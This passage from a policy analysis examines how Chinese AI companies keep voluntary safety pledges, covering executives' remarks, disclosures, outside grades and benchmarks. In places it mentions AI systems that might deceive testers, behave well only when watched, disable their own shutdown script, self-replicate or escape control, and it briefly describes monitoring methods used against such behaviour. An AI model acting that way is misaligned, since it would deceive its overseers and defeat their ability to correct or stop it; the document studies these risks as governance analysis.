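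Neither detail seems like something an executive would have feared to say. The government generally supported open-source models, but a promise of "appropriate" measures did not challenge that support, and CAICT itself warned that month that flaws in open models could spread quickly across borders. Officials later took up the same concern about agents and made rules about it, which suggests that the pledge was slightly early rather than defiant.

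The weak claim, that a pledge makes permitted remarks less risky, still holds after the comparison, but the pledge's wording limits how much it can help. An executive who wanted to mention biological weapons would find nothing in the December text to quote. TC260's framework would be more useful. Its second version lists Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, according to Sheehan and Singer, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that companies helped prepare the third under the CAC's guidance. Quoting a document that the company helped prepare and the regulator approved protects a chief executive better than quoting any industry pledge.

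In Seoul, Zhipu promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks were too high. This promise went further beyond the Chinese state's position than any other. China had joined other governments in warning of catastrophic harm in November 2023, but Zhipu's commitment was much more definite. Zhipu made it without a Chinese sponsor, four months before TC260's first framework. CAICT later left this promise out of its pledge for Chinese companies, even though that pledge had a ministry behind it and 17 signatories to share the exposure.

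## What executives say in their own names

If executives use the pledges as cover, they would likely cite them when someone raises severe risk and make milder remarks of their own than the texts their companies signed. The best-known remarks by Chinese executives on severe risk date from June 2024, when only one of the two pledges existed.

### Four chief executives in Beijing

Four heads of start-ups spoke about safety at that month's conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence (AGI) to nuclear bombs, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot spoke of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhang Peng of Zhipu cited his company's signature in Seoul a few weeks earlier, and Li Dahai of ModelBest spoke only about the risks of deploying models.

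These statements seem at first to fit the cover theory. Of the four speakers, the only one whose company had signed a pledge talked about the pledge. Two of the other three, whose companies had signed nothing, talked about catastrophe.

But Zhang had already signed a much blunter statement in March 2024, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists. The list of signatories in *international dialogues on ai safety* gives his title as founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI. According to Concordia AI, the statement drew five red lines for AI systems: autonomous replication, power seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. Zhang had personally endorsed a red line against power-seeking AI, so he didn't need the Seoul pledge to avoid the subject. He more likely mentioned his company's signature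 on the pledge because it was recent and no other Chinese company had signed.

Four speeches can't show that companies with outspoken leaders avoid pledges, or that signing makes leaders quieter, even though Baichuan, Moonshot and ModelBest are all missing from the December 2024 list. The speeches came six months before the December pledge, so the speakers couldn't have cited it, and CAICT may never have invited the three companies to sign. Concordia AI also gives each speech a sentence or less, so Zhang may have named a danger that the summary leaves out.

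The conference shows that a founder could compare AGI to nuclear bombs at a state-backed institute's event without a Chinese pledge to rely on, three months before TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework. Premier Li Qiang had already told the World Economic Forum in January that human control over AI was a red line, but Wang went much further.

### Leaders of the companies that signed

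The table lists public statements from companies that signed the December text, including some from before they signed.

| Speaker | Occasion | Severe risk named | Pledge cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu | 2023 | Loss of control | Neither existed |
| Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu | International Dialogues statement, March 2024 | Five red lines, including power seeking and weapons | Neither existed |
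| Zhang Peng | Beijing Academy conference, June 2024 | None reported | Seoul Commitments |
| Robin Li | World AI Conference, Shanghai, July 2024 | None reported | None reported |
| An Ant Group executive | World Internet Conference, November 2024 | None reported | None reported |
| Zhang Peng | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | AI far beyond human abilities | None |
| Yan Yijun, vice-president of MiniMax | Comment to Global Times, July 2026 | None | None |
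| Zhipu, with no named speaker | World AI Conference, Shanghai, July 2026 | None | None |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent | CNBC's questions, September 2026 | Declined to comment | Declined to comment |

Robin Li gave the earliest of these warnings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reported that he had cautioned against losing control of advanced AI, when Baidu had signed neither pledge. A year later, at the Shanghai conference of July 2024, he instead argued that foundation models, open or closed, were worthless without applications, and that closed models were more capable, as Sun (2024) reported. These views are compatible with his earlier warning but, unlike it, they help Baidu sell its products.

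A month before the company signed the December text, the Ant Group executive proposed a traffic-light system with "red lights" against AI applications that violate human values. Violating human values falls short of catastrophe, but a red light is a rule for stopping, and the December text contains no such rule.

Most of the plain statements therefore came before the December pledge. The exception is Zhang's signature on the superintelligence statement, which he gave in his own name ten months after the pledge. If the pledge had made such statements less risky, we would expect more of them from 2025 onwards. But there are only a handful of statements, and some of the people who made them were answering questions about something else. The heads of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei must have spoken in public many times in those two years, and one frank answer about loss of control would change this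 comparison considerably.

In July 2026, the AI newsletter Transformer ran the headline *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, referring to Liang Wenfeng. The headline is about trade policy, not the dangers of his models.

### Shanghai in July 2025

Anyone who wanted to warn about catastrophe at the World AI Conference in July 2025 would not have been alone. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo that April, told the main forum that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported both speeches.

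Yu's warning doesn't fit well with the cover theory, that joint texts let people express what they dare not say themselves. He gave it at the session where his institute led the release of the July 2025 Framework. If the theory were right, the Framework should have been blunter than Yu, but it doesn't mention weapons. However, Yu runs a state institute, so he probably had less to fear from officials than a founder would, and he had no customers to frighten.

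None of the severe warnings in Concordia AI's account came from a named executive of a signatory company. This is weak evidence that those executives gave no such warnings, because Concordia AI concentrated on the three most authoritative forums. The conference also had more than 100 smaller forums, and Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance in all.

One business leader, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, did warn of loss of control by signing the Shanghai Consensus, another statement from the International Dialogues. Its signatories pointed to increasing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". StepFun was not one of the 17 original signatories of the December text, or one of the five companies that a new CAICT and AIIA website added that month (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE).

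Three of the plainest speakers, Wang, Yang and Zhu, come from companies that had not signed the Chinese pledge when they spoke, and StepFun and Moonshot were still missing from it after the July additions. The speakers' frankness may have more to do with the type of company they come from than with the missing signature. All three, like Zhang, helped to found start-ups that build language models. Only four of the 22 signatories are start-ups of that type. Most of the others are large or long-established businesses, where a press office is likely to review a chief executive's remarks before a conference.

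### Shanghai in July 2026

A year later Xi Jinping opened the conference himself and said that AI must stay under human control. Paul Triolo, who wrote about the event with Graylin and colleagues, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Xi's speech gave executives who wanted to mention loss of control the best political cover available in China.

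The two signatories whose comments appeared in the press that week used a different part of the speech. Yan Yijun of MiniMax told Global Times (2026) that AI development must uphold openness and sharing, and that the company would work with partners around the world. Zhipu said that competition in AI is not a zero-sum game and that true security comes from openness, not isolation. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a round-up of business opinion, attributes Zhipu's comment to the company but identifies the person behind each of the other 26.

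The comment probably carries the company's name because a press officer supplied it or the journalists left out the speaker. Nothing in it gave an executive reason to hide behind the company. Zhang had signed a call to ban superintelligence nine months earlier, so he would hardly have been afraid to praise openness in his own name.

Both comments were also good for business. Graylin found that foreign customers had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, because people in China pay little for text-based AI. At the same time, Reuters and the Financial Times were reporting that the authorities might restrict foreign access to the country's best models. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks openness was central to all four points in Xi's speech, so a company that praised it could agree with the president while defending its foreign sales. A comment about loss of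 control would also have agreed with him, but it would not have helped sales.

Interest in openness was already evident in September 2025, when Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, told a Shanghai conference that open source had become a variable nobody in AI could ignore (Li, 2025, *2025外滩大会*). By then Wang was running Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, so he wasn't speaking for Alibaba.

Executives will ask for safety rules when the rules suit their business. In the same round-up, Tony Li, the founder of Keenon Robotics, called for a safety assessment framework for humanoid robots. He wanted China to use its early lead in the industry to take a leading role in setting global standards. His company makes indoor delivery and cleaning robots, so he was asking for rules in a field close to his own.

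Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, found that safety was prominent at the conference from the opening ceremony on, while many companies seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run. But it was comparing cheap models with powerful ones, not with safe ones. Companies go to an event like this to find customers, and Huawei used it to present a computing system that links up to 8,192 chips. Yan didn't mention loss of control when answering Global Times, but this means very little because the question was about a government plan for international cooperation.

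### Five refusals in September 2026

CNBC's questions about the American warnings came closer to testing whether the pledge gave executives a safe way to answer dangerous questions, because they were about AI risk. Five companies declined to comment, and all of them except Moonshot had signed the December pledge. If the pledge had provided a safe answer, the four signatories should have found it easier to reply than Moonshot did, but they also declined.

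Z.ai's chief executive had signed a statement on superintelligence less than a year before the refusals, and Moonshot's had talked about models with intentions of their own. Indifference therefore can't be the whole reason their companies chose not to share any views on the subject with an American broadcaster.

Ordinary corporate caution easily explains why the Chinese companies chose not to comment, and few press officers in any country would have advised otherwise. CNBC was asking them about a dispute that American executives had started, in the month when Xi and Trump were due to meet. A careless comment could have annoyed Washington as easily as Beijing. Alibaba and Tencent had a further reason to stay out of it because, according to Graylin, they were lobbying to get off American lists of risky or restricted companies.

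Caution also explains most of the other evidence, including why companies repeat themes the leadership has just endorsed and why Robin Li would rather discuss applications than disaster in front of an industry audience. The cover theory requires further evidence that the pledge changed what someone was willing to say. The only executive in the table who cited a pledge was Zhang in June 2024, and he had been blunter without one.

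### What people say in private

Private conversations can help show whether executives stay quiet in public from fear or indifference. An executive who fears exposure should speak more frankly when nobody will publish their name, while one who doesn't care about loss of control should be as quiet as in public.

Graylin found little concern at the laboratories about loss of control, even though his contacts in Shanghai were anonymous. When they brought up safety, several told him that if America truly cared about it, it would let Chinese developers have more computing power, because a laboratory short of resources is more likely to cut corners. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories treat AGI as one long-term goal among several. They think of it as AI "smart enough to do human work", which gives them less reason to worry about it.

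This is good evidence for indifference, though anonymity doesn't guarantee candour. Laboratory leaders also assured Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, even though the press was reporting that officials had met big technology companies about limiting access from abroad. Graylin suggests innocent explanations, including that the leaders didn't yet know about the plan. But they may have been guarded with a visitor from an American think tank, and if so, they could have been guarded when discussing loss of control too.

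Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, also talked to company leaders during a two-week visit that July. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he argues against the common assumption that China doesn't care about AI safety. He left out names and institutions to protect everyone he met. That was the right way to get frank talk, but it means readers can't compare what an executive says in private with what the same executive says on stage.

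A company's researchers may publish work on AI safety even if its executives say little about it. In January 2025, weeks after Alibaba signed the December pledge, researchers from its DAMO Academy published a paper under their own names on having two strong models debate so that a weaker model learns to supervise them better. Concordia AI classes this as work on superalignment, the problem of keeping control over AI more capable than the people or systems overseeing it. Alibaba's leaders either have some interest in the problem or at least don't mind their staff working on it in public. Technical papers may also feel safer than interviews, because few journalists or officials read them.

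Caution seems to best explain most of what the executives do, though indifference is nearly as plausible at companies where no leader seems ever to have raised the subject. The two often go together, because a chief executive who isn't much worried about loss of control has no reason to take even a small risk by discussing it.

### Risk factors in company filings

Zhipu and MiniMax can also write about danger without their founders giving an opinion. Both companies are listed in Hong Kong, where a listing document has to describe the risks of the business. Lawyers usually draft much of that section, and like a pledge, it uses "we" or "the company" as its subject.

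A prospectus, however, creates almost the opposite incentives to a pledge. A company loses nothing by leaving a danger out of a voluntary pledge, but investors may sue if it leaves a material risk out of a prospectus. In Hong Kong, the directors also accept responsibility for the document collectively and individually, so a founder who sits on the board has a personal reason to disclose more risks. And because a warning to investors about the company's own product is a legal precaution, an official would find it hard to treat it as a political speech.

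The filings are a fairly good test of whether the companies are indifferent to losing control of their models, because companies take a bigger risk by leaving something out of a filing than by including it. If Zhipu or MiniMax told investors that its models might act outside its control, someone at the company would have had to consider the possibility, even if the chief executive avoided it in interviews. If neither mentioned it, indifference would look more likely. A warning about fines for illegal content or damage to the brand would not show this concern, because lawyers would include that for almost any AI company. Even a sentence about loss of control could be boilerplate. It would mean more if it described the company's own agents or tests, and less if the same words appeared in several competitors' filings.

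A clear warning in the filings would also count slightly against the cover theory. The companies could then acknowledge severe risk impersonally without CAICT's approval, and executives could quote their company's prospectus instead of the pledge.

### What would change the assessment

A company that signs late would provide the most useful evidence on whether the pledges give executives cover. The leaders of Moonshot and StepFun have already named loss of control, or something close to it, though neither company has signed the December text. If either company signs and its leaders then begin to answer questions about catastrophe by referring to the pledge, the cover theory would be much more plausible than it is now. The evidence would be stronger still if an executive who had always avoided the subject began to discuss it after signing, in the pledge's own words.

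Indifference is easier to test by asking a company directly about its own products. A reporter could ask MiniMax or Alibaba what it would do if one of its agents disabled its own shutdown script, a question that doesn't involve American politics. A leader who had considered the problem could give a careful but substantive answer, such as who has the authority to withdraw the model, while one who hadn't would probably talk about complying with the rules, as Graylin's contacts did.

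Testing whether ordinary caution explains the silence about AI risk would require knowing how the same companies respond to awkward questions unrelated to catastrophe. Alibaba's silence needs no special explanation if the company is just as quick to decline questions about chip supplies and layoffs, but it is much more notable if the company talks freely about everything else.

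## What the signatories have done and disclosed

A company could prepare for a catastrophe even if its chief executive avoids talking about one, and both pledges should have produced some written evidence of such preparation. Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework, and the companies behind the December 2024 Commitments promised to disclose their safety measures. If joint pledges let companies address severe risk without exposing anyone, companies should be franker in these documents than their executives are in interviews, but so far there is little sign that they are.

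### The frameworks due before Paris

The 16 original Seoul signatories had almost nine months to write their frameworks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. It is fairly easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but harder to judge whether it is good enough. Hemmadi's *AI safety institutes form network* (2024) reported on the day of the announcement that the signatories had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so a few pages of principles would not be enough.

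Later in 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance as patchy worldwide and judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Of the three, Zhipu had signed in May 2024, but MiniMax and 01.AI joined on the Friday before the summit opened on Monday, so on a literal reading they had a weekend to comply.

Zhipu still had no published framework as of 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The same institute had credited the company with a framework in November 2025, but the later finding is more reliable. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, none of them Chinese. Zhipu also answered the institute's survey for the 2026 index, which included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, so it could easily have mentioned a framework if it had one. The earlier credit may have been for a less complete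 document.

The index doesn't grade MiniMax or 01.AI. METR's count, made ten months after they signed, included neither company, and neither seems to have published a framework since. So the judgement in AI Frontiers still appears to hold for all three companies.

Zhipu's missing framework matters more as the company's models improve. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the company released it on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies. With a framework, the public would have known which severe risks Zhipu had tested for and what result would have stopped the release.

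A Chinese organisation has already published a document of this kind. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which signed neither pledge, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that it had written with Concordia AI. According to Concordia AI, the document sets red lines and early-warning indicators for these dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
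- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory also tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for signs that they had crossed these lines. It used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software.

The laboratory's framework makes it harder to blame the authorities for the companies' failure to publish. The laboratory is state-backed, and it discussed deception and self-replication in detail. It also offered its text as a guideline for other developers, so a start-up could have adapted it at modest cost. But the laboratory probably had less to lose than Zhipu, which might lose customers and upset its shareholders if a red line delayed a release. The companies may therefore object more to the thresholds than to mentioning the dangers, in which case a joint pledge would not help them much.

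### Forty-three practices from 18 companies

The December signatories have disclosed more, at least in number. In July 2025, 18 companies reported what they had done under the pledge, and a new website presented 43 of their practices, according to CAICT's January 2026 report. The institute had been collecting this material since March. By July, 22 companies had signed, five of them after the first release, so at least 13 of the original 17 must have taken part. CAICT did not name the 18 companies in the report.

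The practices come under the pledge's six headings: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. CAICT mentions the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency arrangements. These are the right subjects, because a company that published its risk baseline, for instance, would answer one of the main questions the pledge leaves open.

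Concordia AI, which generally welcomes the pledge, found the entries "relatively generic" and of little use for learning about any one company. They may be generic because CAICT merged similar answers. There are fewer than the 108 entries there would have been if each of the 18 companies had reported one practice under each heading, so either CAICT merged answers or many companies reported on only part of the pledge. Concordia AI describes the entries as brief summaries of "common practices", which suggests that CAICT did some merging.

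Severe risk is hard to find in what CAICT reports. The heading on frontier research is the natural place for loss of control or weapons, but none of the examples in the institute's summary mentions either. CAICT may have left out an interesting entry. However, the rest of its report also gives examples of what signatories do, and those are mostly ordinary computer security and content control:

- Tencent's security laboratory built a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure and covers 30 kinds of component.
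- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and other systems for weaknesses such as unauthorised access.
- Ant Group's technology business developed a detector for face-swapping fraud in finance, with a reported accuracy above 98 percent on several test sets.
- China Mobile issued a company guideline on AI risks in its infrastructure and services.

This is useful work, and some of it fits the promises on testing and infrastructure. But CAICT's examples of work on models that might deceive their testers are all foreign. Anthropic, Redwood Research and others proposed confusing a model about whether it is in training or in use, so that it can't behave well only when watched. Apollo Research suggested hiding tests inside ordinary-looking tasks to reveal dangerous abilities. OpenAI and LASR Labs monitor a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. CAICT thanks the signatories Tencent,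 Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their help with the report, so they had a good opportunity to publicize any Chinese example.

Some companies disclose more elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba Cloud is more open than its peers about how prone its models are to misalignment, meaning acting against their developers' intentions. It also notes that Zhipu has some measures against threats from AI systems used inside the company. Both subjects are much closer to loss of control than anything in CAICT's summary. At least in these two cases, the companies disclosed more on their own than through the joint channel, contrary to what the argument about protection implies.

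CAICT has not shown that the disclosures are true. It announced testing and verification in July 2025, in the notice that Secrss reposted. Six months later, it still described testing as something the industry could do in future to make sure that companies' disclosures were accurate and their measures worked. It pointed to a pilot in Singapore, whose organisers had AI systems from companies in several countries tested under a common framework and published a report on the results.

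The evidence of compliance, like the pledge itself, is thus partly collective. Officials at CAICT presumably know which company reported what, but the public gets brief summaries. This arrangement protects weak companies from comparison with strong ones, and executives from questions about particular tests. Companies also have ordinary reasons to prefer it, since they rarely want competitors to read about their security arrangements.

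### DeepSeek and the second round

The July 2025 Framework has no signatures from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or any other company. AI Frontiers suggested that some companies had signed it when it wrote that other important ones, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments that month. The list of signatories to the December text did change in July, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek, one of the original 17, withdrew from it.

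The July text's preamble calls its promises a "code of conduct", and they take the same form as the December promises, so the text is more than a work plan that nobody had yet been asked to sign. Calling it such a plan is still closer to the evidence than saying DeepSeek dropped out, because CAICT described work with the signatory companies as its next step. CAICT seems to have expected the existing signatories to carry out the new version without signing again, though it has not said whether they agreed to this.

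DeepSeek's absence from the July text is therefore not evidence of reluctance. It also doesn't count against the view that the text was meant for foreign audiences, since the organisers weren't choosing companies to impress those audiences.

It remains unclear whether DeepSeek disclosed its practices that month. Eighteen of the 22 signatories did, and DeepSeek could be one of the four that did not. If so, AI Frontiers was right that DeepSeek held back from something, though not from signing a second pledge. If DeepSeek did disclose its practices, it had kept at least a small part of its promise to disclose safety measures within seven months.

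### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published its latest index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies, three of them Chinese, and measures them on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers, and seven outside experts then graded each company in each area. The experts could choose how to weight the indicators. The published marks are averages on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. The individual experts' grades are confidential.

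| | Anthropic | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges signed | Seoul | Seoul and December | December | December | Seoul |
| Overall grade | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
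| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |

The marks show no obvious benefit from signing the Seoul Commitments as well as the Chinese pledge. Zhipu signed both and finished a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed in Seoul. Both companies received a D for information sharing, even though Zhipu had signed the Seoul Commitments, answered the institute's survey and supported the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which are three of the ten indicators in that category. Alibaba Cloud had not answered the survey. Mistral, a French company that signed in Seoul, came last.

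The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which includes the safety of a model's answers, watermarking and privacy, some of which Chinese regulators also check. All three failed on risk assessment, where the experts look for tests of dangerous capabilities and independent review of the results. The companies' disclosures through CAICT show a fairly similar pattern, with attention to everyday safety and little public work on catastrophic risks.

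The index's harshest criticism is of the companies' attitude to the state. It attributes all three companies' ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. The reviewers call leaving severe risk entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". That criticism may be unfair to Zhipu, whose chief executive has personally supported a ban on superintelligence. But it matches what Graylin heard in Shanghai, where laboratories treated safety as following the rules. A company with that attitude might sign CAICT's pledge only because CAICT asked it to.

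There are good reasons not to treat the grades as precise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The Chinese developers could make the same complaint. At least one reviewer, Yi Zeng, has first-hand knowledge of the Chinese system. He heads a safety institute in Beijing and is also listed among the leaders on CnAISDA's website.

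Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so the experts had to judge them on public material, and any private safety work would have counted for little. The index is therefore a better guide to what companies disclose than to what they do. Neither company used the protection that the joint text supposedly gives to tell a foreign questioner about its safety work, even though a policy team could have answered the survey.

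Since the previous index, in winter 2025, Zhipu's overall grade has fallen from D to D-, DeepSeek's has fallen from D to F and Alibaba Cloud's has stayed at D-. The institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, so the two editions aren't exactly comparable. But the companies did not visibly improve in the year after CAICT's disclosures.

Western companies also have trouble keeping promises about severe risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. All four had signed in Seoul, DeepMind through Google. Their retreats were visible because outsiders could compare their published frameworks with later versions. Zhipu has published no such framework, and Alibaba never promised to set a threshold. So a company that stays vague can look more consistent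 than one that made a serious promise and then weakened it.

### The ministry's benchmark

An official test could check the companies' promises without relying on what they choose to disclose. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under MIIT, began building a safety benchmark for generative AI in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the institute was still recruiting companies and experts to help. The test will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to make it fail.

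The benchmark is to include 31 risks in five categories. The CAC-backed standard for chatbots has the same numbers, so the benchmark very probably uses that list. If it does, it will leave out loss of control and help with weapons, as the standard does. "Value alignment" in such a test could simply mean agreement with official values, rather than what foreign safety researchers mean by alignment.

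Chen's report doesn't connect the benchmark with either pledge, and the overlap is small. Tests for data leaks relate to the third December promise, which covers training data and users' private information. Tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, relate to the second promise, on testing. But a good score would show only that the finished model resisted the attacks, not whether the company red-teamed it before release, as promised, or has a safety leader, a risk baseline or an emergency plan. The benchmark has even less to do with the Seoul promise about thresholds.

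CAICT, also under MIIT, already has a benchmark that is more likely to cover severe risk. Its AI Safety Benchmark has grown from 400,000 questions in August 2024 to more than a million items, and it uses over 20 attack methods. In 2025 CAICT redesigned the benchmark to cover five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and "frontier" (前沿). The frontier area could include tests for deception or dangerous knowledge.

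The new centre claims in its notice that current frameworks, which would include CAICT's, don't meet the needs of safety governance. CAICT had complained in January that the industry had no agreed benchmark and that different institutions' results were hard to compare. A second test from the same ministry won't solve that unless the two institutes coordinate. For assessing the pledges, it would be more useful if either institute published results by company and tested for the dangers addressed at Seoul.

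### What happened to the White House pledges

American companies made similar promises a year before Seoul, and researchers have examined their record in more detail. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024. The commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding people who report vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI to address major social problems.

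The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise on model weights, for example, produced three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise by the end of 2024, and zero otherwise. News reports and leaks didn't count.

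The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better, but all six forum members were among the first seven to sign, so the study can't separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum.

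A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have sensible reasons to keep quiet about how they protect model weights. Companies may also have done the same things without the pledge, so a high score doesn't prove that it worked. Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the pledge's design. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring the promises or informing the public about them. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, promises that suit each company's business, and public evidence that outsiders can verify, such as a report six months after signing.

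The December 2024 Commitments did better than the White House pledge in one respect, because CAICT asked for progress reports within three months and had a public website within about seven. But generic summaries would earn a company few points under the study's rules, which require the company's own documents to show what it did. Some of the wording would also be hard to score. A researcher could check whether Baidu had named a safety leader, but not whether its risk baseline was "realistic". A telecom operator and a frontier developer also made the same promises in Beijing, much as some White House signatories promised to protect model weights although they mostly don't develop models.

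The Seoul Commitments are closer to what Wang and colleagues recommend, because they required each company to publish its own document by a fixed date. Outsiders can therefore tell that Zhipu hasn't kept this promise, whereas they can only guess how well Alibaba has kept most of its own. But Zhipu missed the deadline by more than a year without any obvious penalty, and the British government still had the Chinese signature it wanted.
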